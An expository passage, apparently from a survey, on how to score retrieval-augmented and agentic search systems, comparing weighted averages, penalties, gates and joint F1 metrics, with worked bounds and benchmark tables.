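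The gap can be much larger on real company files. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) tested two versions of a deployed system. Both found the gold page in about 62% of runs, but a judge marked 81% to 83% of their answers correct.

Giving the model all the gold documents directly shows how much it could gain from better retrieval. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) did this with a smaller collection of 2,819 documents and 80 of the Onyx questions, each of which needs several documents. The paper's own search method adds pages about people, projects and products that link to the documents mentioning them.

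| Model | Recall with their search | Correct with their search | Correct with gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 73.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | 67.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.1% | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.5% | 80.8% | 80.4% |

Supplying every gold document did not change Sol's correctness, but it raised GPT-5.5's by 13 points. A developer looking only at retrieval scores would still repair Sol's search first, because Sol had the lowest recall. Sol also judged all the answers, including its own, so comparisons between models are less certain than comparisons along each model's row.

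### One model as writer and judge

In the Onyx baselines, GPT-5.4 wrote and judged all the answers. If it scores its own writing more highly, all three baselines should benefit about equally, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable. The absolute scores are less reliable, and a product that uses another company's model could be at a disadvantage.

Jeong and colleagues had two models judge the same set of GPT-5.5 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 62.1% of them correct, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked 83.8% correct. Both judges ranked the six search methods in the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol was the stricter judge even though it belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.5, so this test gives no sign that judges favour answers from their own family.

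Onyx also has a commercial interest, because it sells a search product that ranks first on Sun and colleagues' results page for the benchmark. The documents, questions and code are public, so outsiders can check the results.

### Weighted averages and penalties

A weighted average is the simplest way to turn several scores into one. *Benchmarking agentic RAG on workplace questions* (Desai and Rahmfeld, 2026) used one in Onyx's earlier comparison of its product with ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise and Notion AI. Correctness counted for 40%, completeness for 30%, handling of uncertainty for 20%, and faithfulness and clarity for 5% each. With these weights, an answer with a zero for faithfulness and full marks on everything else would score 95%.

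They did not score retrieval separately, reasoning that its effects appear in the answer. That is reasonable for a buyer comparing products, but it gives a developer less information.

Onyx's product won 64% of comparisons with ChatGPT Enterprise overall, counting ties as half a win. But it won only 29% on five questions too vague to answer, such as "What did we decide?", because it tended to attempt an answer. Five questions are too few to measure this weakness, but the product's designers acknowledge the tendency.

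No choice of weights removes the problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average with at least two measures, a system can rank higher despite being worse on the measure that matters most. Suppose that measure has weight w. If system A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, its average is 1 − w. If system B scores b on everything, its average is b. B is better on the most important measure whenever b is above 0, but A still ranks higher if b is below 1 − w. For example, with a weight of 40% on correctness, a system that is never correct could score 0.60 and beat one that scores 0.55 on every measure. The proof doesn't show how common such reversals are.

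The average can also include a measure of retrieval rather than of the answer. Jeong and colleagues average recall, correctness and completeness on the Onyx questions. Sol scores 78.0 with their search and 87.1 with the gold documents, although its answers were no better in the second case. The nine-point difference comes from recall, which is automatically 100% when the model receives every gold document. They use the gold-document result as a reference point, so it doesn't distort their ranking.

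*LiteRAG* (2026) combines scores twice. It first combines a judge's ratings of correctness, completeness and relevance into one score. That score then counts for 60% of the total, similarity of meaning for 25% and word overlap for 15%. The paper chose these weights on separate validation data and also publishes the three components. But an answer with one wrong month would still get nearly all of the 40% that comes from similarity and overlap.

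Even with a penalty for wrong answers, correct answers can still offset wrong ones. At a penalty of 4, four correct answers cancel out one wrong answer. But penalties can reveal differences that accuracy on attempted questions misses. The three products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested were all right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, although they differed greatly in how readily they answered.

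### A gate and its bounds

A gate gives credit on one measure only if the answer passes a test on another. The Onyx leaderboard uses completeness as the score for a correct answer and gives a wrong answer 0:

combined score = the average over all questions of (correctness × completeness)

Correctness is 1 or 0 for each question, so the leave-policy answer scores 0. If it had given the Oslo date as "unknown" and the judge had accepted the answer, it would have scored 0.83. The gate fixes a weakness of completeness, which alone gives both answers 0.83. But it does not discourage guessing on answerable questions, because refusing to answer at all also scores 0.

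The combined score depends on which answers are complete, so the separate averages don't determine it. They do set limits. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed either of them, so the combined score can't exceed the lower average. For the other limit, note that on every question

(1 − correctness) × (1 − completeness) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives

correctness × completeness ≥ correctness + completeness − 1

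and the same holds for the averages. The combined score can't be negative either, so

lowest combined score = the larger of 0 and (average correctness + average completeness − 1)

| System | Lowest possible | If the two are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Agent | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the published averages don't show which system is better. Multiplying the two averages, as in the middle column, puts keyword search slightly ahead, but it assumes that correct answers are no more complete than wrong ones. Correct answers are probably more complete, which moves both scores towards the right-hand column, where the agent leads.

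The combined score is the share of correct answers multiplied by their average completeness, so we would also need that average to tell whether the agent or keyword search scores higher. The agent has fewer correct answers, so it scores higher only if its correct answers are on average at least 1.14 times as complete as those of keyword search (0.688 ÷ 0.606). If keyword search's correct answers contained 80% of the required facts, the agent's would need to contain about 91%.

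A gate also magnifies disagreements between judges, because one changed verdict can remove all of an answer's credit. For the GPT-5.5 answers that Jeong and colleagues had judged twice, average completeness was 73.1% with Sol and 78.1% with DeepSeek. By the same bounds, the combined score is between 0.35 and 0.62 with Sol, and between 0.62 and 0.78 with DeepSeek. Scores from the two judges are therefore not comparable, even for identical answers.

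### Earlier joint scores

Researchers combined answer and evidence scores before RAG existed. *HotpotQA* (2018) asks systems to give an answer and identify the sentences that support it. Its joint F1 multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, then takes the harmonic mean:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

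If recall is 0 for either the answer or the evidence, the combined score is 0, so a perfect answer can't make up for useless evidence. Joint exact match is even stricter, because it is 1 only if both the answer and the set of evidence sentences are exactly right.

*XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of HotpotQA, points out that joint F1 is not the product of answer F1 and evidence F1. In this invented example, both systems score 0.67 on each.

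| System | Answer precision, recall | Evidence precision, recall | Joint F1 | Product of F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

*Compiled Memory* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to agents, defines "joint F1" as the product, so its results may not be comparable with those that use the original formula.

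FEVER, the dataset of claims to verify, uses a gate. *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019) explains that a system earns a point only if its verdict is right and the evidence it submits (at most five sentences) includes all the gold evidence. KILT, a 2021 benchmark that combines several Wikipedia-based tasks, similarly counts an answer's score only if the system ranks a complete set of gold pages at the top. However good the rest of the leave-policy answer was, it would fail this test because the amendment is missing.

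Evidence gates suit tasks where the user has to check the answer against its sources, but they depend heavily on complete labels. On the Onyx semantic questions, a gate that required the gold document would remove at least 16 of the agent's 53 correct answers. Some of those answers may have had good support in another document.

### Arguments for and against one number

A leaderboard has to rank systems, and separate scores don't always give a single ranking. In a weighted average of correctness and completeness alone, the agent beats keyword search only if completeness has more than about 62% of the weight. Someone compiling a list of contracts affected by a new law might accept that weight, but a help desk answering simple questions probably wouldn't. Reporting the two scores separately lets readers choose their own weights.

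The usual objection to free choice is that sellers can advertise whichever measure favours their product. A fixed formula prevents this if the evaluator announces it before seeing the results. It works less well if the formula keeps changing, and Onyx moved from a weighted average in February 2026 to a gate in May. Publishing the components alongside the fixed score takes little extra work and lets readers test other weights.

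The case for a combined score is stronger in training, because an automatic process needs a target. The first version of the method in *Compiled Memory* extracted lessons only about reaching the right answer on HotpotQA. Answer F1 improved, but the system got worse at identifying the supporting sentences. The next version covered both, with joint F1 as the main measure. A combined target can therefore protect a quality that would decline under a narrower one, but only if someone includes that quality; joint F1 wouldn't stop the same process from damaging tone or format.

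A single score is also a poor guide to what went wrong. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) counts a task as successful only if the answer matches exactly, the search found all the required evidence, the citations are valid and every tool call has the right format. Across nine models, the success rate was 0 under each of four faults: an out-of-date index, an empty tool result, a user without permission and data from another session. These faults need different repairs, and a user without permission should not get the answer at all. When the system used another session's data, the retrieved documents supported about 78% of the answers, so checking faithfulness alone would have missed most of the failures.

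A yes-or-no release decision doesn't require an average score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends checking the essential requirements first and using a combined score only to rank the systems that meet them. *AGO AI Quality Gate* sets a threshold for each measure and reports the proportion of passes instead of an average of judge scores. If the judge's output is unreadable, the software does not record a 0, because that would look the same as the score for a terrible answer.

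Sampling error can push a system just above or below a threshold, but the choice of what to measure matters more. In a small test with one model and eight tasks, Shams added controls that made a system decline when its evidence was unsafe to use. Strict success fell from 25 to 24 of 72 cases, because every refusal counts as a failure under that measure. The number of cases handled safely, by answering correctly or declining when appropriate, rose from 36 to all 72.
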